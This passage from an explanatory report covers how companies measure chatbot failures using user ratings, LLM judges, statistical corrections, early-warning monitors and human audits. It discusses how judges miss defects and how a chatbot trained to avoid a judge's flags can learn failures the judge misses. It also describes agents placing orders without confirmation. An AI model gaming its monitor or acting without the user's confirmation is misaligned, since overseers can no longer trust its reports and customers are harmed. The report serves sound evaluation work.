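| A reply in the wrong language | One reply | Medium |
| A wrong price or total | One reply and the cart | Low |
| Wrong items in the cart | Several turns | Low |
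| An order placed without confirmation, or a confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| "Confirm my order" applied to the wrong proposal | The whole conversation | Almost none |

The last column gives the researchers' own assessment, not measured rates. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, remembers a dairy allergy and says to confirm anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. A judge that looks only at the tone of the last reply would not detect that the agent had skipped this check.

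### What the judge noticed

The gate's score of zero is weak evidence of what the judge could detect, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes stopped a conversation from passing. Of the 125 notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its form had no category for such problems.

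Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defect but the system then discards its note. That is probably true of some notes, but others may be false alarms. When two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine. Together they flagged 20% of the conversations, whereas the judge had written notes on 57% of the larger set. The study does not report how many notes matched a confirmed defect, so the judge's sensitivity remains unknown. Connecting the notes to the gate would catch more defects but might also block many sound conversations.

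The exact share of defects the checks catch will differ elsewhere, because the script favoured complicated orders, which produce the kinds of error the checks are worst at catching, and all the conversations involved one brand. The two annotators' counts differed, which shows that the reviewers also missed defects, so the true number was probably higher.

### Why a judge can agree with people and still miss failures

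When most answers are good, a judge can agree with human reviewers most of the time by approving nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

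The last two columns here are calculated from those figures, taking 96% and 25% for the typical judge:

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback caught | Verdicts that are right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Typical model | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

The judge that never finds a failure scores highest on plain accuracy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure in the last column, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Any judge that ignores what it reads scores 50% on this measure, no matter how rare failures are.

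Their argument concerns comparisons between chatbots. The difference between two chatbots' failure rates, as reported by a judge, equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This factor is 0.21 for the typical model in the table, so a real improvement of five percentage points would look like about one point. Someone who reads the flagged conversations may prefer a judge whose flags are more often correct, even if its balanced accuracy is lower. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 32% of the flags from the judge with the higher balanced accuracy were correct, compared with 41% from the other judge.

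Using more judges helps only if the voting rule corrects for their leniency. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected feedback if at least four judges voted against it, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

A judge also needs the right evidence, which the customer-service judges that saw only the dialogue lacked. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), all at the company Hosho, tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by keeping the instructions the same and changing only what the judge could see. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The chatbot replied that its sources did not say, although one of them gave a price per square foot. The judge found nothing wrong with the answer until it also saw the source. On a larger set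 of claims, access to the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 57–59% to 78–80%. The cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive judge without it, which cost at least ten times as much.

### Correcting the flagged rate

A company that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the share of conversations flagged to the share that failed. Let π be the true failure rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged rate *p* consists of the failures the judge catches and the sound conversations it flags by mistake:

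$$p = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99%. The true failure rate is then

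$$\frac{0.03+0.99-1}{0.20+0.99-1} = \frac{0.02}{0.19} = 10.5\%$$

Out of 10,000 conversations, about 1,053 failed, and the judge flagged 211 of them. It also flagged 89 of the 8,947 that did not fail, for a total of 300 flags. The raw failure rate of 3% is therefore less than a third of the true rate, about 10.5%. If fewer than about 1.2% of conversations failed, the same judge's raw rate would be too high, because false alarms would outnumber missed failures.

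The correction depends heavily on two numbers that are hard to measure. If the judge flags 3% of conversations, the estimated failure rate is:

| | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 10% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Sensitivity 20% | 5.6% | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Sensitivity 30% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

If 10% of conversations fail, people would have to read about 500 to find 50 failures. Even with 50 failures, a sensitivity estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way, wide enough to cover all three rows. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same problem. If an agent's gate flagged 10% of conversations, their rough sensitivity estimate and a range of assumed specificities would imply a true failure rate anywhere from 29% to 56%.

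A company that only wants to know whether failures are below a limit can use the formula in reverse. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into a flagged rate. With the judge in the example, a limit of 5% failures corresponds to flagging 1.95% of conversations, so if the judge flagged 3%, the chatbot would have missed its target.

### When the correction breaks down

If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 20%, the result is −5.3%. The result is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false-alarm rate the company assumed. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because specificity was estimated from three labelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results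 to zero, which removes the impossible value without making the estimate more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a gate that flags nothing provides no information about the true failure rate. This is right for their gate, because its sensitivity to ordering mistakes was zero and its specificity was 100%, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. But the absence of flags is informative if the check has a known sensitivity above zero. If a judge that catches 20% of failures flags none of 100 conversations, the true failure rate is probably below 15%, since a higher rate would produce at least one flag more than 95% of the time.

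A correction that works for one chatbot can mislead for another. Suppose version A fails in 10% of conversations and version B in 7%, but B's failures are more obvious, so the judge catches 40% of them, compared with 20% of A's. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of each version's successful conversations, it flags 2.9% of A's conversations and 3.7% of B's in total. A company that corrects both figures with the sensitivity it measured on A will estimate failure rates of 10% for A and 14.4% for B, and reject the better version.

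*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), by Fiedler, a researcher at the job site Indeed, reports such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same correction for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model's answers before trusting a comparison.

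This also limits a method that Jain and colleagues propose. They used human labels on five models' feedback to estimate all the judges' error rates together, then predicted what share of other models' feedback was valid. Their predictions were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, but the method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled examples. They can also set separate ranges for cases where the judge is more or less confident. In their tests, using separate ranges cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Both methods still need people to check some conversations.

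### Rare failures produce mostly false alarms

Even a judge that misses nothing can be wrong in most of its alarms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. Suppose a check for this problem has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, and that 0.076% is the true rate:

| Per 100,000 conversations | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the problem | 76 | 76 |
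| Without it | 99,924 | 999 |

Only 76 of the 1,075 alarms are correct, or about 7%. That share rises to 43% with a specificity of 99.9%, and to 88% with 99.99%. A judge with 99% specificity would raise about a million false alarms a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, the volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration.

The 0.076% figure is the share of conversations that a language model flagged as severe, uncorrected for the model's errors. If the model wrongly graded one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about 50 of every 76 flags would be false. The published check of its grades was too lenient to rule out an error rate that small. The true rate could also be higher than 0.076%, because the first screening step removed some conversations that had a problem.

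A second judge could review the alarms. If it also had perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, it would clear all but about ten of the 999 false alarms, and 88% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, language models tend to misjudge the same texts, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

### Length, tone and family resemblance

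Some of a judge's mistakes are caused by features unrelated to quality. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges pairs of answers in which one was better, then changed something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they repeated the question unaltered.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% from GPT-4o, both older OpenAI judges, but no more than 6% from any of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored answers that were padded to make them longer, while all five newer judges penalized padding, sometimes so strongly that they rejected the better answer once it was padded.

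The newer judges were at least as sensitive to emotional language and invented citations as the older ones. On questions with definite answers, changes in padding and tone lowered their accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Part of that drop could be justified, because an older model wrote the altered answers and may have made them less clear as well as more emotional. A judge may also be right to distrust a citation that does not exist.

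Other evidence on length is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges on one standard test, but warns against generalising from this result. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A company therefore can't apply a standard correction for length and would have to test its own judge with padded answers.

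Judges also favour their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how much support the same answers received from judges of different families. Judges from all four families tested gave answers from their own family extra support, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily. These were open models from 2024, but newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers.

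Strict criteria give automatic judges less room to favour their own answers, but some still do. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. In a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

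This matters when a company grades its chatbot with a model from the same developer, as Anthropic did when it used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade Claude's conversations. If a company switches its chatbot to a model from the judge's family, the measured failure rate may fall even though the answers are no better.

### Alerts before the conversation ends

A judge that reads only finished conversations can't help users during them. An early-warning detector has to decide after each turn whether to raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Intuit and Princeton University, studied how soon that evidence appears. Three language models read failed conversations and agent tasks and rated how strongly each turn pointed to the failure. Few turns pointed to it strongly, and the first that did usually came more than halfway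 through.

The researchers then trained a small monitor using only the final outcome of past conversations. It combines a forecast that becomes available early with a search for the few revealing turns, which is more accurate but slower to respond. A setting α, between zero and one, tells it how to trade accuracy against speed. The monitor learns when to stop by maximising

$$\alpha\times\text{accuracy} - (1-\alpha)\times\text{delay}$$

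A high α makes it wait longer. The table compares its best accuracy, however late the alarm, with that of a large language model asked after every turn how likely failure was:

| Task | Turns strongly signalling failure | Average position of the first | Small monitor | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Booking appointments | 5.4% | 84% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
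| Persuading people to donate | 9.0% | 59% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Using apps | 11.3% | 63% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 9.5% | 69% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The small monitor also offered a better trade-off between accuracy and speed on all five tasks. Each decision cost less than a thousandth as much as one by GPT-5.2, so checking every turn is practical. However, the monitor needs past conversations with known outcomes, and a company may have to retrain part of it when the chatbot changes.

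The more often a detector checks a conversation, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn, a detector would interrupt about 18% of sound conversations that lasted 20 turns. Most alerts can also be false when failures are rare. In a service where 5% of conversations fail, only about 17% of alerts from a detector with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be correct. That may be good enough for offering the user a human agent, but a company that ended the conversation at every alert would mostly cut off users whose conversations were going well.

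## How should ratings, automatic checks and human review be combined?

Ratings and automatic checks each find failures that the other misses, so a company can use both to sort its conversations into groups. People can then review a random sample from every group, including conversations with neither a bad rating nor a flag.

### An audit of 100,000 conversations

Suppose that 2,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 conversations have a thumbs-down and that an LLM judge has flagged 12,000, including 1,500 of those 2,000. Reviewers read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each group:

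| Marks on the conversation | Conversations | Failures in the sample | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down and flag | 1,500 | 90% | 1,350 |
| Thumbs-down only | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Flag only | 10,500 | 50% | 5,250 |
| Neither | 87,500 | 10% | 8,750 |
| All | 100,000 | | 15,650 |

About 15.7% of the conversations failed. Only 10.5% of the failures have a thumbs-down and 42% have a flag, while 56% have neither.

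An engineer looking for bugs should start with the conversations that have both marks, because nine out of ten of them are failures. To measure how often the chatbot fails, reviewers also need to read unmarked conversations. Without those, they would count 6,900 failures, less than half the total. They would also conclude that the judge catches 96% of failures (6,600 of 6,900), because they would never see most of the ones it missed.

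Using the overlap between users' thumbs-down ratings and the judge's flags to estimate how many failures both missed can give too low a number, because obvious failures tend to get both marks. The judge flagged 1,350 of the 1,650 failures with a thumbs-down, or 82%. If it had caught 82% of all failures, its 6,600 correct flags would imply a total of about 8,070. The true total is nearly twice that, because the judge caught only 37.5% of the failures that users did not mark.

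Some companies already review conversations that look fine. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 case studies with a survey of people who build AI agents. Of the 31 respondents who answered about evaluation, 74% reported using human checks and 52% reported using LLM judges. Every case-study team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. Typically, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, and experts read the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

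Social media companies have a similar problem with user reports. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that many harms go unreported, and that some users were looking for the harmful content and so don't report it. They therefore sample content and have a language model label it.

### How uncertain is the total?

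The 10% failure rate among unmarked conversations comes from ten failures in 100 reviews. Its 95% range is about 5.5% to 17.4%, or 4,800 to 15,300 failures. The total number of failures has a margin of about 5,200 either way, and this group accounts for 96% of the statistical uncertainty in that total.

The company can narrow that margin without paying for more reviews by drawing more of the 400 conversations from the unmarked group, where a small error in the rate changes the total most. If reviewers read 300 unmarked conversations, 60 with only a flag and 20 from each of the other groups, the margin falls to about 3,300.

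Reviewers' mistakes also matter most in this group. If reviewers wrongly fail one in 20 sound conversations and miss no real failures, a measured failure rate of 10% means a true rate of 5.3%. Nearly half of the 8,750 estimated failures would then be sound conversations, and a larger sample would not correct this. Having a second person check the conversations marked as failures would help.

Random samples can miss rare dangers. A problem that affects one in 1,300 conversations would probably not appear in a random sample of 400. Even if reviewers read 1,000 unmarked conversations and found no case, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that for events as rare as signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. For such problems, a company has to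 use targeted checks to look for likely cases and accept that its estimate of the total will be rough.

### Correcting the judge with a random sample

A company can also draw one random audit sample from all its conversations and use it to correct the judge's flagged rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and extended it to many kinds of statistics. For a simple average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" survey statisticians already used.

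Let *J* be 1 if the judge flags a conversation and 0 if it does not, and let *H* be 1 if a reviewer finds a failure and 0 otherwise. With *N* conversations in total and *n* in the audit sample, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-J_j)$$

The first term is the share of all conversations that the judge flags. The second is the reviewers' verdict minus the judge's, averaged over the audit sample. If the judge misses more failures than it wrongly flags, as it does here, the second term raises the estimate.

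Suppose reviewers read 400 random conversations and find 66 failures, while the judge flagged 56 of the same 400. The reviewers' rate is higher by 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 12% rate across all conversations gives an estimate of 14.5%. The true rate in this example is 15.65%.

The reviewers' verdicts alone would have given 66/400, or 16.5%, which is closer. By chance, 14% of the sample had a flag, compared with 12% of all conversations. The formula subtracts the full two-point difference, as if every extra flag meant an extra failure. But 55% of flagged conversations are failures, compared with about 10% of unflagged ones, so a flag raises the chance of failure by only 45 percentage points.

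*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight, λ, that sets how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H + \lambda(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_{\text{audit}})$$

$\bar H$ is the failure rate that reviewers found, and the two $\bar J$ terms are the shares of conversations the judge flagged, first among all conversations and then in the audit sample. Setting λ to zero leaves out the judge, while setting it to one gives the original formula. The best value here is about 0.45, the difference in failure rate between flagged and unflagged conversations. The estimate is then 16.5% − 0.45 × 2% = 15.6%.

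All of these designs use 400 reviews:

| Design | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 reviews from each of the four groups | 5.2 |
| Random sample, reviewers' verdicts only | 3.6 |
| Random sample, original correction | 3.7 |
| Random sample, weighted correction | 3.3 |
| 300 unmarked, 60 with only a flag, 20 from each other group | 3.3 |

The judge helps little here because it often disagrees with the reviewers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels a metric can save is roughly the square of its correlation with human verdicts. In this audit that share is 0.16, so the company could get the precision of 400 reviews from about 336. Counting thumbs-down as well as flags would raise the share only to about 0.19, because few conversations have a thumbs-down.

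*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and not using a judge for this purpose below 0.2. By that rule, the company should estimate its failure rate from the reviewers' verdicts alone or improve the judge. The flags still help find failures, since a reviewer finds about five times as many among conversations with only a flag as among unmarked ones.

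### What the correction assumes

The audited conversations must be a random sample of the ones the company wants to describe. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, the average difference would be −45 points and the original formula would give a failure rate of −33%. A company that samples some groups more heavily has to weight the results by group size, as in the four-group audit.

The company must also settle the judge's prompt before looking at the audit results. Arawjo warns that changing the prompt after looking at disagreements, even informally, makes the judge appear more accurate than it is on new conversations. The guide recommends at least 30 human labels for each version of a system, but in this example 30 reviews would contain only about five failures.

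Finally, the reviewers' verdicts have to measure what the company cares about. The method corrects the judge towards the reviewers, so any mistake the reviewers share remains in the estimate.

This correction, unlike the one based on sensitivity and specificity, does not divide by a number that may be close to zero. Fiedler found that the weighted version therefore became unreliable more gradually as judges got worse. However, it generally needs new human labels for each chatbot version, which adds to the cost of an A/B test. With very few labels, Shen and colleagues' method may be more accurate because it reduces noise by introducing a small bias.

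The correction is still needed when a judge agrees well with human reviewers. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which many researchers would consider excellent. Tests on its raw verdicts still found a significant difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports validating such a correction on public data and a live A/B test.

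### High ratings and many flags

When ratings are high but the judge flags many conversations, either users are happy with bad answers or the judge is flagging good ones. Reviewers can find out which by reading flagged conversations that users rated highly. They need the evidence that the user lacked, such as the booking record or the tax rules, or bad answers may mislead them too.

Both explanations can be true at once. In the invented audit, half of the conversations with only a flag were failures and half were sound. Until someone has read a sample of these conversations, high ratings are a poor reason to dismiss the flags. Similarly, OpenAI's revised launch rules allow testers' doubts to stop the launch of a model that users like.

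### Low ratings and few flags

When users complain but automatic checks find little, the checks may be measuring the wrong thing. This happened to Anthropic in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating in early March but at first could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

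It eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, because long waits had made the program appear frozen.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it told Claude to keep most final answers to 100 words and the text between its actions to 25. The planned tests showed no harm, but a broader set later found a 3% drop in performance.

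Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. It credited users who sent reports through the product or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Fortune (2026) reported that by then several users had said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

The changes affected different users at different times, which made the overall pattern hard to interpret. Suppose a bug affects 5% of sessions and reduces satisfaction in them from 80% to 50%. Overall satisfaction falls by only 1.5 percentage points, and a company would need about 11,500 ratings from before the bug and 11,500 from after it appeared to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With ratings from only the affected type of session, it would need about 36 from each period. A company should therefore compare ratings by software version, type of session and date before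 it treats complaints as noise.

Users can also give low ratings because of problems the transcript doesn't show, such as slow answers or usage limits, or because they dislike a justified refusal. Reading a sample of low-rated conversations that the judge passed will usually reveal the cause. If it is a real defect, the company can add a check for it. A practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) similarly turned instinctive likes and dislikes about a product's answers into written criteria.

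### Ratings that move with the audience

Ratings can fall even when the chatbot has improved for every kind of request. Suppose everyone leaves a rating, and that users begin to ask for more help with code, which is harder than writing:

| | Share of conversations about writing | Satisfied, writing | Satisfied, code | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80.0% |
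| This month | 60% | 92% | 45% | 73.2% |
| This month's results with last month's mix | 80% | 92% | 45% | 82.6% |

Overall satisfaction fell by 6.8 points, but with the mix of topics held constant it rose by 2.6. Holding the mix constant uses the same weighting by topic that corrects for uneven response rates.

Holding the mix of users constant when comparing ratings can hide a real problem if the chatbot itself changed the mix. For instance, writers may have left because the new version annoyed them, and the ratings of those who stayed would not reflect their departure. A company can check by keeping the old version running for a random share of users. If the mix changes equally in both groups, the new version is probably not responsible.

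### What only the user can report

A user may know something that they didn't mention and a reviewer doesn't know, such as that they want a vegan recipe, or that the groom hates jokes about his job when they ask for a wedding speech. The user is also the best judge of whether the tone is right and the answer suits their taste.

An automatic judge can learn some of a person's preferences from their past ratings. In their benchmark of personalised satisfaction, Wang and colleagues gave a judge a summary of what each person had liked and disliked in other kinds of tasks. The summary compared answers the person had scored three with those scored four to find what made an answer acceptable to them, and compared fours with fives to find what made it excellent.

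The researchers used F1 to measure how well judges found dissatisfying answers. F1 ranges from zero to one and is high only if a judge finds most of those answers and raises few false alarms. The judge with the summary scored 0.37, judges with no information about the person scored at most 0.30, and a method that reused the person's earlier scores got 0.24. That method had almost matched the correlation between the summary judge's scores and people's scores, but knowing how generously someone rates helps much less in finding the answers they will dislike.

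Even 0.37 is a low score. A judge would get it if it found 37% of the dissatisfying answers and was right about 37% of the answers it flagged. The participants were mostly students planning things in Chinese, so the result may differ for other people and tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend using the judge to screen new models before a study with real users, but warn against using it to replace that study.

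*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared users' ratings of a coaching chatbot with ratings from experts and a language model. Each of 31 people discussed a concern about sleep, fitness, habits or everyday life with five versions of the chatbot, for 155 conversations in total. After each conversation, they answered 19 questions on a five-point scale. Three professional coaches and the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then answered the same questions based on the transcripts.

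The table shows agreement as an intraclass correlation, where one means identical scores and zero means no agreement. The researchers considered values above 0.4 fair.

| Questions about | Experts and users | Model and users | Model and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use and personality | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working relationship with the coach | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivation to change | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
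| Clear, measurable goals | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

On most questions, the experts matched users better than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, partly because the researchers averaged three experts' scores. A newer model might do better than Gemini. But the experts' agreement was also far from perfect, and they did no better than Gemini on motivation.

The model agreed with users most on the questions about goals, but none of those questions significantly predicted how satisfied users were. A realistic, engaging personality and good handling of feedback did predict satisfaction, and the model was much worse on the group of questions that covered personality. A company that relied on this model would have measured the coach's goal-setting fairly well but missed much of what users cared about.

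The experts considered it important for a coaching chatbot to explore a client's motivation, but users were less satisfied when it did so. This may be because one version that followed the advice kept asking questions. Only 3% of users ranked that version in their top two, compared with 61% for another version that had the same expert instructions but made recommendations sooner. Reading the transcripts alone might not have revealed when helpful questions became tiresome.

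### Does a metric survive being used for training?

Critics of automatic metrics often cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a company trains its chatbot to avoid the judge's flags, the chatbot may learn to fail in ways the judge misses. In the invented audit, the flagged rate on the company's dashboard might halve from 12% to 6% while the true failure rate stayed at 15.65%.

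A random audit would expose this, because the average difference between reviewers and the judge would grow from 3.65 to 9.65 points. The corrected estimate would not change. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to trust a judge that the company also trains on, but it is weaker when people keep checking the judge.

Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026), about software that classifies the company's data, recommends keeping evaluation separate from optimisation. Evaluators should use different models and prompts from the system they test, along with fixed reference sets and labels that people have reviewed. This helps, though different models can miss the same errors, and a fixed set gradually stops resembling what users ask. Each audit should therefore use new conversations, which developers should keep out of training until they no longer need them for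 measurement.

### Who may read the conversations?

People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers' secrets, and most do not expect a stranger to read it. Restricting access protects them but also makes failures harder to find. In its account of an earlier decline in Claude's quality, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. Auditors most need to read these unreported conversations, which the controls make the hardest to access.

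A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names and other identifying details, limiting who can read the sample and deleting it afterwards. Even without names, a detailed personal story can sometimes reveal who wrote it. In an audit of 400 conversations, reviewers read only 0.4% of the 100,000. LLM judges can cover the rest without a person reading them, but the company still has to process private text.

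Asking permission respects users more but brings back the selection effect. Suppose the company asks a random sample of users, 60% agree, and reviewers find failures in 15% of their conversations. The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, because nobody has reviewed the conversations of those who refused. If users have agreed to automatic checks, the company can narrow this range by comparing how often the judge flags conversations in each group. For especially sensitive subjects, protecting privacy may justify accepting a wide range.

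### Is human review worth the money?

At the pace of ABC-Eval's annotators, the 400 reviews would take about 100 hours. Reducing the margin of error in the invented audit to one percentage point would take about 4,300 reviews, or more than 1,000 hours, even with the weighted correction.

Few decisions need that much precision. A margin of 3.3 points is enough to show that the true failure rate is well above the 2% of conversations with a thumbs-down. To show that an update reduced failures by one point, a company would have to pay for more reviews or find a better judge.

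A company can save money by using reviewers only for what can't be determined from records, and by asking them one specific question instead of many. If it can afford only a few hundred reviews a month, it can spread them over the weeks and combine the results into a usable monthly estimate. Reviewing every week also gives it a chance of noticing a serious new failure before the month ends.
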